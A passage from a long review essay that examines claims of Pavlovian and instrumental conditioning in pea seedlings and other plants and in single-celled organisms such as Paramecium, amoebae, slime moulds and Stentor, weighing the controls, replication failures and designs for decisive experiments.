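The best-placed attempt to repeat the experiment has not produced a published result. MINT Lab at the University of Murcia, led by the philosopher Paco Calvo, obtained seeds and methods from the original article's corresponding author, which should have removed the doubts about the cultivar and the unpublished details. The project ran from 2018 to 2022 with funding from the US Office of Naval Research's international branch.

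In 2023 Aditya Ponkshe, Jacobo Blancas Barroso, Charles Abramson and Calvo reported on the group's difficulties. They identified eleven problems that anyone repeating the work would have to solve, according to MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants*. The problems ranged from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to the apparatus and the experimental design, and the team proposed solutions.

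The group planned to photograph the seedlings at intervals throughout, to meet its own objection to opaque mazes. It also planned to use more seedlings and publish a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance to prevent another change of benchmark after the results are in.

Neither results from the preregistered study nor any other attempt to repeat the pea experiment appears to have been published by late 2026. A replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists only Markel's attempt to repeat the work of Gagliano and colleagues, and records it as a failure. The atlas omits the Murcia attempt, so it may omit others too.

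Other attempts may well have failed and gone unpublished. Markel told Discover that he had struggled to publish his replication because editors did not consider it innovative enough. Mannie Liscum, the phototropism specialist, said he could not tell whether other scientists had ignored the pea result or had tried and failed to reproduce it.

### How far the failure counts against learning

Markel's results cast the most doubt on the original baseline, that undisturbed seedlings always grow toward where they last received light. His larger groups and blind scoring make his result for undisturbed plants hard to dismiss as a fluke, although a different cultivar or different lamps could still explain it.

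The results are less informative about whether peas can learn, though Markel had a good chance of finding an effect of the size first reported. Suppose the last light steered a third of his plants and the rest split evenly, so that two thirds of the undisturbed plants followed it. If 65% of the tested plants had grown where the fan predicted light, as in the original experiment, his comparison of 61 plants with 60 would have detected the difference about nine times in ten.

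But plants may have been unable to learn from the light if it could not change which way they grew. If only the third that responded to the light could learn, about 55% of the tested plants would have grown away from the last light, compared with 33% of the undisturbed ones. The larger comparison would have had about a 60% chance of detecting this difference and the smaller one about 40%, so the chance of both missing it would have been almost a quarter. An unreliable unconditioned stimulus would probably also slow learning in the plants that did respond, making the effect even harder to detect.

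Gagliano's reply also conflates two effects of light. To serve as a US, light has to make a seedling bend while it is on, but it does not have to determine where the seedling grows the next day. Pavlov's food, similarly, did not have to keep a dog salivating overnight. Markel's seedlings might have bent towards the light each time it was on and then straightened up in the dark. In that case the light would have worked as a US, and the even split among undisturbed plants would not explain the lack of learning. Neither laboratory measured bending during training, so nobody knows whether this happened.

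Neither experiment settles whether peas learn. But Gagliano and colleagues claimed that they do, and their evidence depends on a baseline that the only published replication attempt did not reproduce.

### A decisive replication

An experimenter should first find the conditions under which light makes pea seedlings bend, by growing the varieties Massey Gem and Green Arrow under fluorescent tubes and under red and blue LEDs, with the mazes close together and far apart. Time-lapse photographs, taken under light that does not affect growth, would show whether each seedling bent during a session and whether the bend lasted. Training should start only once the light reliably produces bending, with longer sessions if an hour proves too short.

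The test should then balance every influence on growth other than learning. Half the plants would train with the fan and light on the same arm, and half with them on opposite arms. On the test day, half of each group would have the fan on the arm where the light last was, and half would have it on the other arm.

| Training | Fan on the test day | Arm where the fan predicts light |
|---|---|---|
| Same arm | Beside the last light | The arm lit last |
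| Same arm | Opposite the last light | The other arm |
| Opposite arms | Beside the last light | The other arm |
| Opposite arms | Opposite the last light | The arm lit last |

If the four groups are equal in size, plants that simply follow the last light will enter the arm where the fan predicts light in two groups and the other arm in the remaining two. The same is true of plants that always grow towards moving air, or always away from it. If the fan disrupts growth and plants enter an arm at random, about half will enter the predicted one. In each case, about 50% of plants overall will grow where the fan predicts light, so a clearly higher share would be evidence that the seedlings had learned from the pairing.

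Detecting a true rate of 65% with 80% probability would take about 85 scored plants, and detecting a rate of 60% would take about 195. At Markel's rate of exclusion, the experimenter would have to start with roughly 145 plants for the first or 330 for the second. Both numbers are feasible, since Markel started with 480. The experimenter should preregister the exclusion rules and the analysis, have someone blind to the treatments score the photographs, and ideally run the same protocol in a second laboratory.

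If the light was shown to make the seedlings bend and they could detect the air movements, a result near 50% would be strong evidence that peas do not learn this association on this schedule. If the light failed to steer even Massey Gem seedlings grown under the original lamps, the problem would lie in the 2016 baseline, and the experimenter would need a different unconditioned stimulus before testing for learning.

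### Later claims in other plants

Other researchers have built on the pea result. Bhandawat and colleagues (2020), in *Sound as a stimulus in associative learning for heat stress in Arabidopsis*, paired sound with damaging heat. Their plants received 20 minutes of music, 20 minutes of music and heat together, and 20 minutes of heat alone. In 2025, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reported a similar experiment with ultrasound and drought, in which the response was a change in gene activity. Five days after a single period of training, one stimulus alone seemed to produce the gene response normally produced by the other.

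Gene activity has an advantage over growth because it can change within a short experiment and then change back. But it also makes sensitisation a serious worry. Sound is a mechanical disturbance, and a plant that has recently survived heat or drought may react more strongly to any disturbance. An experimenter needs an unpaired control group to rule this out.

The tomato findings are at most further evidence that some plants can form associations, although the article presents them as confirmation of the work on peas and *Arabidopsis*. They involve a different species, different stimuli and a different response, and they don't resolve the problem with the pea experiment's baseline. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2024 review of plant memory, still describes the pea experiment as having demonstrated that peas can form an association.

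Kirkman (2025) studied *Mimosa* again in a bachelor's thesis, *A Study of Habituation Behavior and Pavlovian Conditioning*, using an apparatus that could deliver stimuli and photograph plants for weeks without human contact. An algorithm blind to the treatments measured how far the leaves moved. Over 28 days, plants that received paired changes in airflow and vibration differed from control plants in the size of their unconditioned response. Kirkman calls this preliminary and still unclear evidence of Pavlovian conditioning. That caution is sensible, because conditioning should produce a new response to the conditioned stimulus, and a change in the response to the unconditioned stimulus could have other causes. The apparatus may prove more useful than the result, since it removes several sources of human error that affected earlier work.

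All these experiments, from the 1960s onwards, tested for Pavlovian conditioning, so like the pea experiment they are relevant only to reading (a) of the reinforcement definition. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier reviewed the *Mimosa* literature in 2016 and found no studies of instrumental or operant conditioning. They outlined a possible experiment in which a sensor would detect a leaf opening or closing and trigger a puff of air or a change in the light. They noted that researchers would first have to find out what works as a reward for a plant, and for how many presentations it keeps working.

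## The dispute over conditioning in Paramecium

None of the plant experiments gave a plant control over its reward. *Paramecium* is better suited to experiments that do, because it swims. An experimenter can put food in one place, or switch on a current only when the cell enters one half of a trough, and see whether the cell comes back. A cell whose swimming or clinging changed because of its consequences would meet reading (b) of the reinforcement definition.

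### Gelber's baited wire

Beatrice Gelber began training *Paramecium* as a graduate student in psychology at Indiana University, where B. F. Skinner was training pigeons. She wanted to know whether the cells would learn to approach a wire if she repeatedly used it to feed them bacteria.

Gelber's first study, published in 1952, consisted of two experiments, which she summarised in the Indiana Academy of Science's *Psychology*. Each experiment used 12 cultures of about 128 closely related cells. In the first, six hungry cultures received 40 training trials. On each trial she lowered a platinum wire into the culture for 15 seconds, with 25 seconds between trials. Before every third trial she wiped a very small amount of bacteria onto the wire, so the wire carried food about 13 times in less than half an hour. Six matching cultures received no training. The second experiment was the same, except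 that the wire never carried food.

To test the cultures, Gelber lowered a sterile wire, waited three minutes and counted the cells clinging to it. More cells clung in the cultures trained with food than in the matched untrained cultures (P close to 0.005) or in the cultures trained with a bare wire (P below 0.01). Training with a bare wire had no detectable effect.

*Comparative Physiology*, a 1966 review by McConnell, reports that untrained cells typically avoid a clean wire. The bare-wire cultures show that the trained cells had not simply got used to the wire. But Gelber had no cultures that received bacteria without the wire, or both at separate times, so she could not tell whether food alone made cells more likely to cling.

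She later found that cells still clung to a clean wire three hours after widely spaced training trials, but not after closely spaced ones. Further work extended the effect to about 12 hours. According to McConnell, fewer cells clung immediately after 15 training trials than two or three hours later. The number then dropped sharply at four hours, peaked again at nine and reached zero by 19. Memory in animals sometimes improves a little after training, but McConnell found the second peak hard to reconcile with anything known about animal memory. Leftover food does not obviously explain the two peaks either.

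### Food left in the dish

In 1957 Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with *Paramecium*, proposed an explanation that did not involve learning. The wire leaves bacteria behind in the centre of the dish, and cells gather there to feed. Food also makes *Paramecium* more likely to stick to any surface it bumps into. A clean wire lowered into the centre would therefore collect cells even if they had learned nothing about it.

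Jensen repeated Gelber's procedure with a baited wire in distilled water. He found many bacteria near where the wire had been and few further away, and swirling the dish as Gelber had did not spread them evenly. He also added bacteria to untrained cells and reported that the cells clung more. McConnell says these cells clung to the wire, but Gershman and colleagues say they clung to the bottom of the slide and that Jensen used no wire in that experiment. If Gershman and colleagues are right, Jensen showed that food makes cells cling more, but not that it explains the number of cells on Gelber's wire.

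Gelber replied that she had failed to reproduce Jensen's findings, and estimated that he had used about 1,000 times as much bacteria as she had. His distilled water also contained no *Paramecium* to eat what the wire left behind. She compared this to measuring how much steak remains in a dish with no hungry dog in the room. She added that a wire with food attracted more trained cells than food alone. This result does little to answer Jensen, because if food makes cells stick to surfaces, a wire gives them another surface to stick to.

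Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment in 1958 and saw the same clinging. When they stirred some trained cultures vigorously and immediately lowered a clean wire, the effect was gone. Mingee (2013), in *Retention of a Brightness Discrimination Task in Paramecia, P. caudatum*, adds that cells in another of Katz and Deterline's control groups gathered near bacteria without training. Katz and Deterline concluded that Jensen was probably right.

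McConnell objected that Katz and Deterline had not tested how stirring affects the cells. He pointed out that even a well-trained rat might not run a maze immediately after being shaken. Katz and Deterline could have checked the effect of stirring by stirring an untrained culture and then placing food in its centre. If those cells also failed to gather there, the stirring would explain the result.

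Tests in the dark could also help, because a cell can follow chemicals from bacteria without light but probably cannot detect a wire at a distance. Gelber reported in 1956 that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark. This is good evidence against Jensen's explanation, since leftover food should have attracted them anyway. But Katz and Deterline ran the whole experiment in the dark, including the training, and still found the effect, so their cells could hardly have learned to recognise the wire by sight. No later laboratory appears to have tried to resolve the conflict between these results.

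Gelber gave her best answer to Jensen at a conference in Cambridge in 1964. She trained two cultures of 250 cells and one of 500, and left three similar cultures untrained. She then fed one of the smaller trained cultures and its untrained match enough bacteria for every cell to divide, adding them at the side of the dish. Ten hours later she lowered a clean wire into all six cultures. After 12 minutes, every trained culture had significantly more cells on the wire than any untrained one. The daughters of trained cells clung to the wire as much as trained cells that had not divided.

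One of the untrained cultures had received a large meal, so food in the water was not enough to make cells cling to a wire. Ten hours also gave the cells enough time to eat what the training had left behind. But the experiment compared only three trained cultures with three untrained ones, so even if training had no effect, all the trained cultures would outrank the untrained ones by chance one time in 20. Gelber also put the extra food at the side, so she still had no untrained culture with food in the centre, where Jensen thought the problem lay.

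### The 2021 reassessment

Gelber's work had almost disappeared from the literature when Gershman, Balbi, Gallistel and Gunawardena reviewed it in 2021. They did not repeat any of her experiments, but they concluded that the experiments, despite some limitations, "convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning".

Gershman and colleagues make a good case against Jensen. He changed both the fluid and the amount of bacteria, so his measurements do not show how much food remained in Gelber's dishes. They also make an argument that was not available in 1957, because it depends on Rescorla's later work on contingency. If Jensen's heavy dose of bacteria left food in the water after he removed the wire, the wire no longer predicted food, so he should not have expected conditioning.

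They explain the stirring result in a similar way. Stirring spreads bacteria through the dish, so the cells find food away from the wire, and the link between wire and food breaks down. This is less convincing, because Rescorla's animals received extra shocks throughout training, whereas Katz and Deterline stirred after training and tested the cells straight away. The cells would have had to unlearn within moments what they had learned over the whole of training. Gershman and colleagues also do not discuss the experiment in the dark, which is harder to reconcile with learning about a wire.

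The reassessment therefore shows that the critics did not refute Gelber, but it does not show that she was right. Gershman and colleagues list molecules involved in animal memory that have relatives in ciliates, such as calmodulin and protein kinase C. Those molecules also have other functions in cells, so their presence makes learning in *Paramecium* more plausible but is not evidence that it happens.

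Judith Van Houten, a *Paramecium* specialist at the University of Vermont, wrote to Gershman and his colleagues that Gelber's experiments were flawed and that associative learning does not fit what biologists know of the cell's physiology. She told The Scientist that behavioural studies of *Paramecium* must start from that physiology. Gershman thinks the original criticisms persisted because they matched what people already believed about single cells.

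Sympathy for the idea can also mislead people. Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts that McConnell, who defended Gelber, had also reported conditioning flatworms. Gershman's laboratory later failed to condition them. Gershman said in 2021 that his laboratory was planning experiments with *Paramecium*. It has since reported work on *Stentor*, after which he told Refractor that associative learning may have begun before brains. No one appears to have published a modern repetition of Gelber's experiments.

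A good replication would test the cells in clean water. It would also need a group that received the same bacteria in the same spot from a pipette, because a recent meal might make cells slower or stickier even in clean water. A third group would receive the wire and the food at separate times, and the person counting the cells would not know which group they came from.

Even a successful repetition would not show what kind of learning occurred. Gershman and colleagues treat the wire as a conditioned stimulus and the bacteria as an unconditioned stimulus, which makes the learning Pavlovian. But a cell had to reach the wire to eat from it, so cells that approached got more food, and that reward could have strengthened approaching, as reading (b) requires. An experimenter cannot apply Sheffield's method of cancelling the food to 128 cells in one dish, but could train a single cell and withdraw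 the wire whenever the cell came near. If the cell still learned to approach, reward for approaching could not be the reason.

### Escaping from a tube

Other experimenters let the cell's own swimming determine what happened to it. In 1940 J. W. French drew single *Paramecium* cells into a narrow glass tube that opened into a pool of culture fluid. A cell took about 30 seconds to escape into the pool at first and about 15 seconds after a few trials. French called this trial-and-error learning, which would make it instrumental learning.

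Applewhite and Gardner suspected in 1973 that something the cell left in the tube affected its later swimming. Mingee reports that they could not reproduce the improvement when they cleaned the tube before each trial. William Rucker and his colleagues at Mankato State University reproduced it and found that tube width, time between trials, temperature and water acidity did not explain it. The cells still escaped faster two and a half hours later.

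Several laboratories have seen cells escape faster, but this does not show that escaping rewarded them. In a 1994 study of *Stentor*, cells in an upright tube swam downwards more often over time even when the only exit was at the top. Confinement may change how a ciliate responds to gravity, and in French's experiment swimming downwards happened to lead out of the tube.

The Mankato team also tried the reverse arrangement. They made capture in the tube depend on how active a cell was in the drop, and these cells came to swim more slowly there. Control cells, captured at the same times regardless of what they were doing, did not speed up. If the slowing was specific to cells whose activity led to capture, the team had weakened a movement by punishing it, as reading (b) describes. This is the most direct evidence of its kind for *Paramecium*, but it is limited. The team's later article does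 not give the size of the difference and cites only a conference abstract for the result, which the abstract called "possible" instrumental avoidance. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Vibration and shock

The Mankato team turned to a Pavlovian design because they found it hard to identify which stimuli mattered in the tube experiments. In *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) trained cells one at a time and without food, which avoided the leftover food that had complicated Gelber's work.

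Each cell swam in a 10-millimetre glass tube that had an electrode at each end and was mounted on a loudspeaker. The speaker vibrated for four seconds (the CS), and the cell received an electric shock (the US) during the last two. The shock always made the cell jerk backwards and spin, but the vibration rarely had this effect on untrained cells. The team counted a jerk or spin in the first two seconds, before the shock, as a learned response.

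They gave each cell a score for how much its responses increased over ten trials:

L = Σcᵢrᵢ / √(Σcᵢ²).

Here rᵢ is 1 if the cell responded on trial i and 0 if it did not, and the weights cᵢ run from −9 on the first trial to 9 on the last in steps of 2. A cell that responds on every trial or on none scores zero. The highest possible score is about 1.38, for a cell that responds only on the last five trials.

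| Aim of the experiment | Cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a learned response | 40 | Responses increased with vibrations of 400 and 500 Hz, but not significantly with 300 Hz |
| Rule out sensitisation and pseudoconditioning | 30 | Average score of 0.70 with paired stimuli and −0.11 with unpaired ones |
| Compare pairing with random timing | 30 | Paired cells responded more during training and in later tests without shock |
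| Remove the response and restore it | 10 | Scores of 0.60 in training, −0.77 with vibration alone and 0.58 in retraining |
| Test memory after 24 hours | 25 | Trained cells did better in retraining than untrained cells did in their first session |
| Train cells to tell two vibrations apart | 20 | Average score of 0.36 for the vibration paired with shock and 0.01 for the other |

The unpaired and random groups received as many shocks as the paired cells, so damage or chemical changes in the water cannot easily explain the difference. Hennessey and colleagues later gave ten of the unpaired cells paired trials, and these cells acquired the response. Learning it should have been difficult if unpaired training had taught them that the vibration meant safety.

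The timing of the trials could also explain the difference between paired and unpaired cells. For unpaired cells, each vibration began seven seconds after a shock ended, compared with 16 seconds for paired cells. If a shock leaves a cell briefly unresponsive, the unpaired cells would have responded less for that reason alone. In the experiment with two vibrations, the harmless one also always came sooner after a shock. But the third experiment largely rules out this explanation. After training, paired and random cells both had a 30-second pause and then received the vibration without a shock, and the paired cells still responded substantially more.

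The evidence for memory after a day is weaker, because the comparison with untrained cells had only five cells in each group. The experimenters also judged the jerks and spins by eye. They recorded the responses and scored them again from the video with much the same result, but they do not report that the scorers were unaware of each cell's training.

This experiment provides the best-controlled evidence of conditioning in *Paramecium* and included both of the main control groups for Pavlovian learning. But no independent laboratory appears to have repeated the experiment in the decades since. The cell received the shock regardless of what it did, so the result supports only reading (a).

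### Light, dark and an attractive current

A third line of work began at the University of Toledo in the early 2000s. Armus and Montgomery found that a weak electric current attracted *Paramecium* to the area around the cathode (the negative electrode) and repelled it from the area around the anode (the positive electrode). They could therefore use the current as a reward, switching it on and off without adding anything to the water.

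In 2006 Armus, Montgomery and Jellison placed single cells in a trough with one bright half and one dim half. Each trained cell received brief pulses of current, two a second, while it was in the half with the cathode. That half was bright for some cells and dim for others. One control group received no current. In a second group, the yoked controls, each cell received the same pulses at the same times as a trained partner, regardless of its own position in the trough.

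Electric current changes how the cilia beat, so the cell turns towards the cathode. Extra time near the cathode during training is therefore not evidence of learning, which has to be tested with the current off. In those tests, trained cells spent longer than controls in the half where they had received the current. When the team swapped the bright and dim halves, trained cells followed the brightness to the other side, so they were not simply attracted to something left near the cathode. In another study, cells that received current in the anode half came to spend less time there, and gradually returned once the current stopped.

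Mingee repeated the cathode experiment in the same laboratory to see how long the memory lasted. She analysed 111 of her 306 cells, excluding, among others, every trained cell that had not increased its time in the rewarded half. The remaining trained cells spent about 60% more time there than controls at the end of training, which she took as a replication. But selecting cells this way would produce some difference even if none had learned. With no delay before the test, trained cells stayed longer in the rewarded half than controls did, though many may have been there already when the test began. In a second experiment, the difference disappeared after a one-minute delay. Hennessey and colleagues had reported memory after 24 hours, so either the two laboratories were studying very different kinds of learning or one of them was measuring something other than learning.

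*Paramecium Learning* (Alipour, Dorvash and colleagues, 2018) reports an independent repetition, which the other experiments lack. At Shiraz University of Medical Sciences in Iran, the team rewarded some cells in the bright half and others in the dim half, and analysed the two groups separately. Over three 90-second tests without current, cells rewarded in the bright half spent 153 seconds there, compared with 105 seconds for controls. Cells rewarded in the dim half showed no learning. When the team combined the groups, as Armus and colleagues had, cells appeared able to learn either association.

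*Paramecium* normally avoids bright light. Alipour and colleagues propose a model that may explain why only one group changed. In their model, light raises the level of the signalling molecule cyclic AMP, which makes the cell swim faster and so leave the bright half sooner. The current slows the cell and keeps it in the light, where cyclic AMP accumulates. Later the cell swims fast everywhere, so it no longer leaves the bright half sooner than the dim one. Consistent with this, the trained cells spent close to half their test time (57%) in the bright half, which suggests that they had stopped avoiding light rather than come to prefer it.

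This model does not require a link between light and current, but Alipour and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as support for associative learning. They did not measure cyclic AMP. A simpler test of the model would be to keep untrained cells in bright light, without any current, for as long as the trained cells spent there, and see whether they also stop avoiding it. The yoked controls at Toledo do not settle this, because they were matched for pulses but not for time in the light. In a follow-up, Alipour, Hatam and Seradj (2022) found that the sedative midazolam disrupted the effect while a drug that interferes with the cell's internal scaffolding did not, but a sedative may simply alter how the cell swims.

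Alipour and colleagues also question the original control data. Since the cathode half was bright for half the cells and dim for the rest, control cells should have spent an average of about 45 seconds of each 90-second trial there, but they spent about 30. The reported difference between trained and control cells was no larger than that shortfall.

Armus, by contrast, told the University of Toledo that there was "no doubt" the cells learned to go to the dark side, because they reversed direction when he moved it. A general dislike of light would make untrained cells reverse too, but Mingee reports that the untrained controls did not. The two laboratories disagree about whether *Paramecium* can learn to seek the dark, possibly because of differences in lighting or in the cells themselves.

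The procedure is instrumental, because the current depended on where the cell swam, but any learning could have been Pavlovian. Brightness also went together with the current, so a cell might have learned to associate the two and approached whichever brightness had signalled the current. The yoked controls experienced neither relation consistently, so comparing them with the trained cells cannot show which relation the trained cells learned. An experimenter could test the Pavlovian explanation by changing the brightness of the whole trough and switching on the current only when it was dim, whatever the cell did. If the cell then preferred the dim half of a divided trough, it could have developed that preference without being rewarded for swimming there.

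The Toledo laboratory also tried using the same current to reward a discrete action instead of staying in a place. The blog ncbi rofl (2011) reprinted the abstract, which reports no learning in 40 cells and suggests that learning discrete actions may require a nervous system. One failure with one kind of reward cannot establish that a nervous system is required. But reading (d) requires learned control of arbitrary actions, and this experiment did not find something close to it in *Paramecium*.

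## Conditioning claims for amoebae, slime moulds and Stentor

The Toledo experiments on *Paramecium* used an electric current as the reward. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), a team based mainly in Spain, instead used an electric field as the signal. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, they reported that *Amoeba proteus* could link one end of the field with a chemical that attracts it.

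### Amoebae that crawled to the wrong electrode

In a strong electric field, *Amoeba proteus* crawls towards the cathode. It also crawls towards nFMLP, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that bacteria release and that may therefore indicate food. De la Fuente and colleagues put the peptide at the anode, so that the two tendencies conflicted. They then tested whether cells that had followed the peptide to the anode would still go there without it. The field was the CS and the peptide was the US.

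The cells were in the middle of a shallow glass chamber that connected two wells of salt solution. Agar bridges carried the current in, keeping the electrodes out of the cells' water. The team starved the cells for 24 hours beforehand and used only those that were firmly attached and moving well.

The researchers first watched groups of 50 cells for 30 minutes. With no stimulus, the cells wandered in all directions. In the electric field alone, all 50 moved towards the cathode. With the peptide alone, 86% moved towards the peptide.

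For training, the team exposed 180 cells to the field and the peptide together for 30 minutes. About 53% moved to the anode, where the peptide was, and nearly all the others moved to the cathode. The team then tested 85 of the cells that had gone to the anode. It kept them in clean medium for five minutes, moved them to a chamber that had never contained the peptide, and switched on the field. It later retested some of them with the electrodes swapped.

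| Test with the field alone | Time from end of training to end of test | Cells that moved to the anode |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes' rest | 35 minutes | 70 of 85 (82%) |
| Electrodes swapped, after another 3 minutes' rest | 68 minutes | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Electrodes swapped, after another 30 minutes' rest | 95 minutes | 14 of 25 (56%) |

A cell counted only if it was still heading for the anode after at least 15 minutes, or if it started towards the cathode and then clearly turned round. The people who measured the tracks did not know which test each came from. Swapping the electrodes showed that the cells were following the anode rather than returning to a particular end of the chamber.

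The team reports that the effect lasted 44 minutes on average, but this average includes only cells that turned back during a test. In the first test, 43 of the 85 cells were still heading for the anode when the test ended, so the average does not show how long the effect usually lasts.

A smaller experiment on a related amoeba, *Metamoeba leningradensis*, gave a similar result. During training, 62 of 160 cells (39%) moved to the anode. When the team tested those 62 without the peptide, 71% went there again.

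### What the amoeba controls leave open

In one control, De la Fuente and colleagues exposed 50 cells to the peptide for at least 30 minutes and then to the field, and all 50 moved to the cathode. In another, they exposed 25 cells to the field twice, swapping the electrodes the second time, and the cells moved to the cathode both times. So earlier exposure to either stimulus alone did not change the cells' direction in the field. Nor had half the cells preferred the anode all along, because some cells in these groups should then have moved to it.

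The controls did not include an unpaired group. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that, instead of conditioning the cells, the peptide might cause some of them to reverse the way they move in an electric field. If so, exposure to both stimuli would alter the cell's steering for an hour or so, and the cell would then crawl to the anode wherever the peptide had been.

An experimenter could test this by putting the peptide at the cathode during training, or spreading it evenly through the chamber. If the cells learned where the peptide was, neither arrangement should make them crawl to the anode later, but both might if the combination of stimuli reverses their steering.

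The cells that moved to the cathode during training were also in the field while peptide spread from the anode, reaching the middle of the chamber within two minutes. When the team retested 25 of these cells in the field alone, all 25 went to the cathode again. The pairing therefore changed only cells that had crawled towards the peptide, and this difference also needs explaining.

Those cells met more and more peptide as they crawled, and this rise may have strengthened the movement that produced it. If so, the learning would be instrumental and would fall under reading (b) of the reinforcement definition. Alternatively, the peptide may have had a stronger effect on some cells, both attracting them to the anode and altering their steering. To separate these possibilities, each cell could have a yoked partner that received the same rise in peptide whichever way it crawled. The first cell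 should change more than its partner only if the consequences of its movement mattered.

If the learning was Pavlovian, it is relevant only to reading (a), on which a state is valenced if it can serve as a US. Gershman and colleagues define Pavlovian conditioning as learning about a stimulus that is "motivationally attractive or aversive", but the peptide is attractive in the sense that amoebae crawl towards it, which is at most functional valence. The cells did this before any training, so conditioning them adds no evidence that the peptide feels good to them.

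De la Fuente and colleagues concede that they cannot strictly call the result classical Pavlovian conditioning, because they had not run the complete set of control procedures (they cite Rescorla 1967). They are less cautious in their abstract, where they conclude that single-celled organisms can change how they move "by associative conditioning".

The main follow-up is *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (2021), which analysed the movements of more than 2,000 cells and added a third species, *Amoeba borokensis*. It makes a chance result very unlikely, but it is not an independent repetition. Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, who wrote *Unicellular associative conditioning*, a preprint of the comparison between species, include several members of the 2019 team. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiment.

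### Slime moulds and regular cold spells

Apart from habituation, the best-known claim about slime moulds is that they can anticipate a regular event without a signal. In *Amoebae anticipate periodic events*, Saigusa and colleagues (2008) exposed *Physarum* to three cold, dry spells at regular intervals, and it moved more slowly during each one. The team then kept conditions favourable, but some of the slime moulds still slowed down when the next spell was due.

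According to Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, between 35% and 60% of the slime moulds slowed at the first time another spell would have come, depending on the interval between spells. About 10% slowed at all three such times, and 40% did not slow at any of them.

A slime mould could do this without learning that one stimulus predicts another. *Physarum* moves by rhythmic contractions that push fluid back and forth through its tubes. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* describes these oscillations as the basis of its behaviour, including its apparent problem-solving. Researchers have also found chemical cycles in *Physarum* that are linked to the contractions.

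Suppose *Physarum* contains many such cycles with different periods, and a cold spell pushes each of them towards the point where the organism moves slowly. If spells come every hour, a cycle that takes about an hour will be near that point whenever the next spell arrives, so the pushes add up. Cycles with other periods will be at different points each time, so the pushes will partly cancel out. The result is a group of cycles that are roughly in step and have the same period as the spells.

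An hour after the last spell, these cycles reach the slow point together and the slime mould slows down. The response then fades because the cycles have slightly different periods. If the periods vary by up to a tenth either side of an hour, some can be about a tenth of a cycle early or late after one hour, and three tenths after three. By then they are too far out of step to produce a clear slowdown.

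Mueller and colleagues note that an electronic circuit can also reproduce this behaviour if it includes a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. They add that nobody agrees on what would act as the memristor in a living cell. But the circuit shows that a fairly simple physical system can anticipate a rhythm.

Anticipation is still relevant to conditioning. Dogs in Pavlov's laboratory that received food at fixed intervals began to salivate shortly before it was due. Psychologists call this temporal conditioning, and some treat the passage of time as the conditioned stimulus. But anticipatory behaviour could come from either a learned association with elapsed time or oscillations that have synchronised.

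A better test would make the cold spells irregular, so that the slime moulds could not predict them from an internal rhythm, and put a brief light before each one. If these slime moulds began to slow down at the light, and a group given light and cold at unrelated times did not, the first group would have learned a relation between two stimuli.

Shirakawa and colleagues tested for conditioning more directly in *An associative learning experiment using the plasmodium of Physarum polycephalum* (2011). In 2016, Boisseau and colleagues still left open whether slime moulds can learn associations.

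### Rhythm in Amoeba proteus

Mueller and colleagues looked for the same kind of anticipation in *Amoeba proteus*. They kept 21 cells in the dark, one at a time, and exposed each to four flashes of blue light, which slows or stops the flow of fluid inside an amoeba. Each flash lasted 10 or 20 seconds, and the dark gaps lasted between 60 and 100 seconds, depending on the cell. After the fourth flash, the team kept filming in the dark and measured the flow at the three times when further flashes would have come.

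At the first of these times, the typical speed of flow fell by a statistically significant 30%, from about 23 to 16 micrometres per second, and then rose again. The group as a whole did not slow significantly at the second or third time.

Mueller and colleagues also found that 19 of 21 cells slowed by more than 20% at the first expected time and that 6 did so at all three. They concluded that about a third of the cells had kept the rhythm for several minutes. But their measure compares a cell's slowest three seconds in one period with its median speed in the period before, so it often shows a drop when nothing has happened. In the recordings from before any flashes, 5 of the 21 cells passed the same threshold in one stretch and 8 did in another, which is as many as at the second expected flash. The results are therefore much better evidence that the cells anticipated one missing flash than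 that they kept the rhythm.

Even the first result would be stronger with a comparison group given four flashes at irregular intervals, because several flashes might cause a later slowdown whatever their spacing. The team saw similar results with different dark gaps, which counts against a slowdown that always comes after the same delay. But they tested each gap on only four to eight cells, too few to analyse separately, and the people measuring the flow knew when the flashes were due.

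The mechanism is less clear than in *Physarum*, because *Amoeba proteus* has no veins or rhythmic contractions. Mueller and colleagues suggest that oscillations in actin, the protein that amoebae use to crawl, might act as the timer. They cite work on another amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, whose actin responds most strongly to stimulation repeated about every 20 seconds. The flashes in their experiment came every 70 to 120 seconds, so nobody has yet found a matching oscillator.

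None of these rhythm experiments supports reading (b), even if the anticipation is real. The cold spells and flashes came whether or not the organism slowed down, so no consequence could have strengthened the slowing.

### Weak and strong taps in Stentor

The newest conditioning claim comes from Samuel Gershman's laboratory at Harvard, which has also studied habituation in *Stentor*. *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*, by Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman, appeared as a preprint in 2026. In early June, the laboratory's *Working papers* still listed it as submitted. No peer-reviewed version or replication by another laboratory appears to have followed.

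Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes dishes that each held a few dozen cells. The team let the cells settle for several hours, then tapped each dish from below with a device. In one stage, the cells received only strong taps and habituated. Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению*, a Russian press report, reports 60 strong taps, 45 seconds apart.

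In the conditioning stage, a weak tap (the CS) came one second before each strong tap (the US). The pair repeated every 45 seconds, which gave contracted cells time to stretch out again. Few cells contracted at the weak tap at first. Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам* reports that the proportion rose and then fell over ten pairs, while Refractor reports that it rose during the first ten trials and fell afterwards.

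Gershman told reporters that this rise and fall does not appear when cells receive only weak taps. Repeating weak taps is therefore not enough to make them more effective. Sensitisation by the strong taps could still explain the pattern, because the comparison cells received no strong taps.

Sensitisation is a serious alternative because it can produce the same curve. A strong tap might make a cell more responsive to any disturbance for a minute or so, including the next weak tap. The cell is also habituating. If sensitisation builds up quickly and habituation slowly, the response to the weak tap will rise and then fall, even though the cell has learned nothing about the order of the taps.

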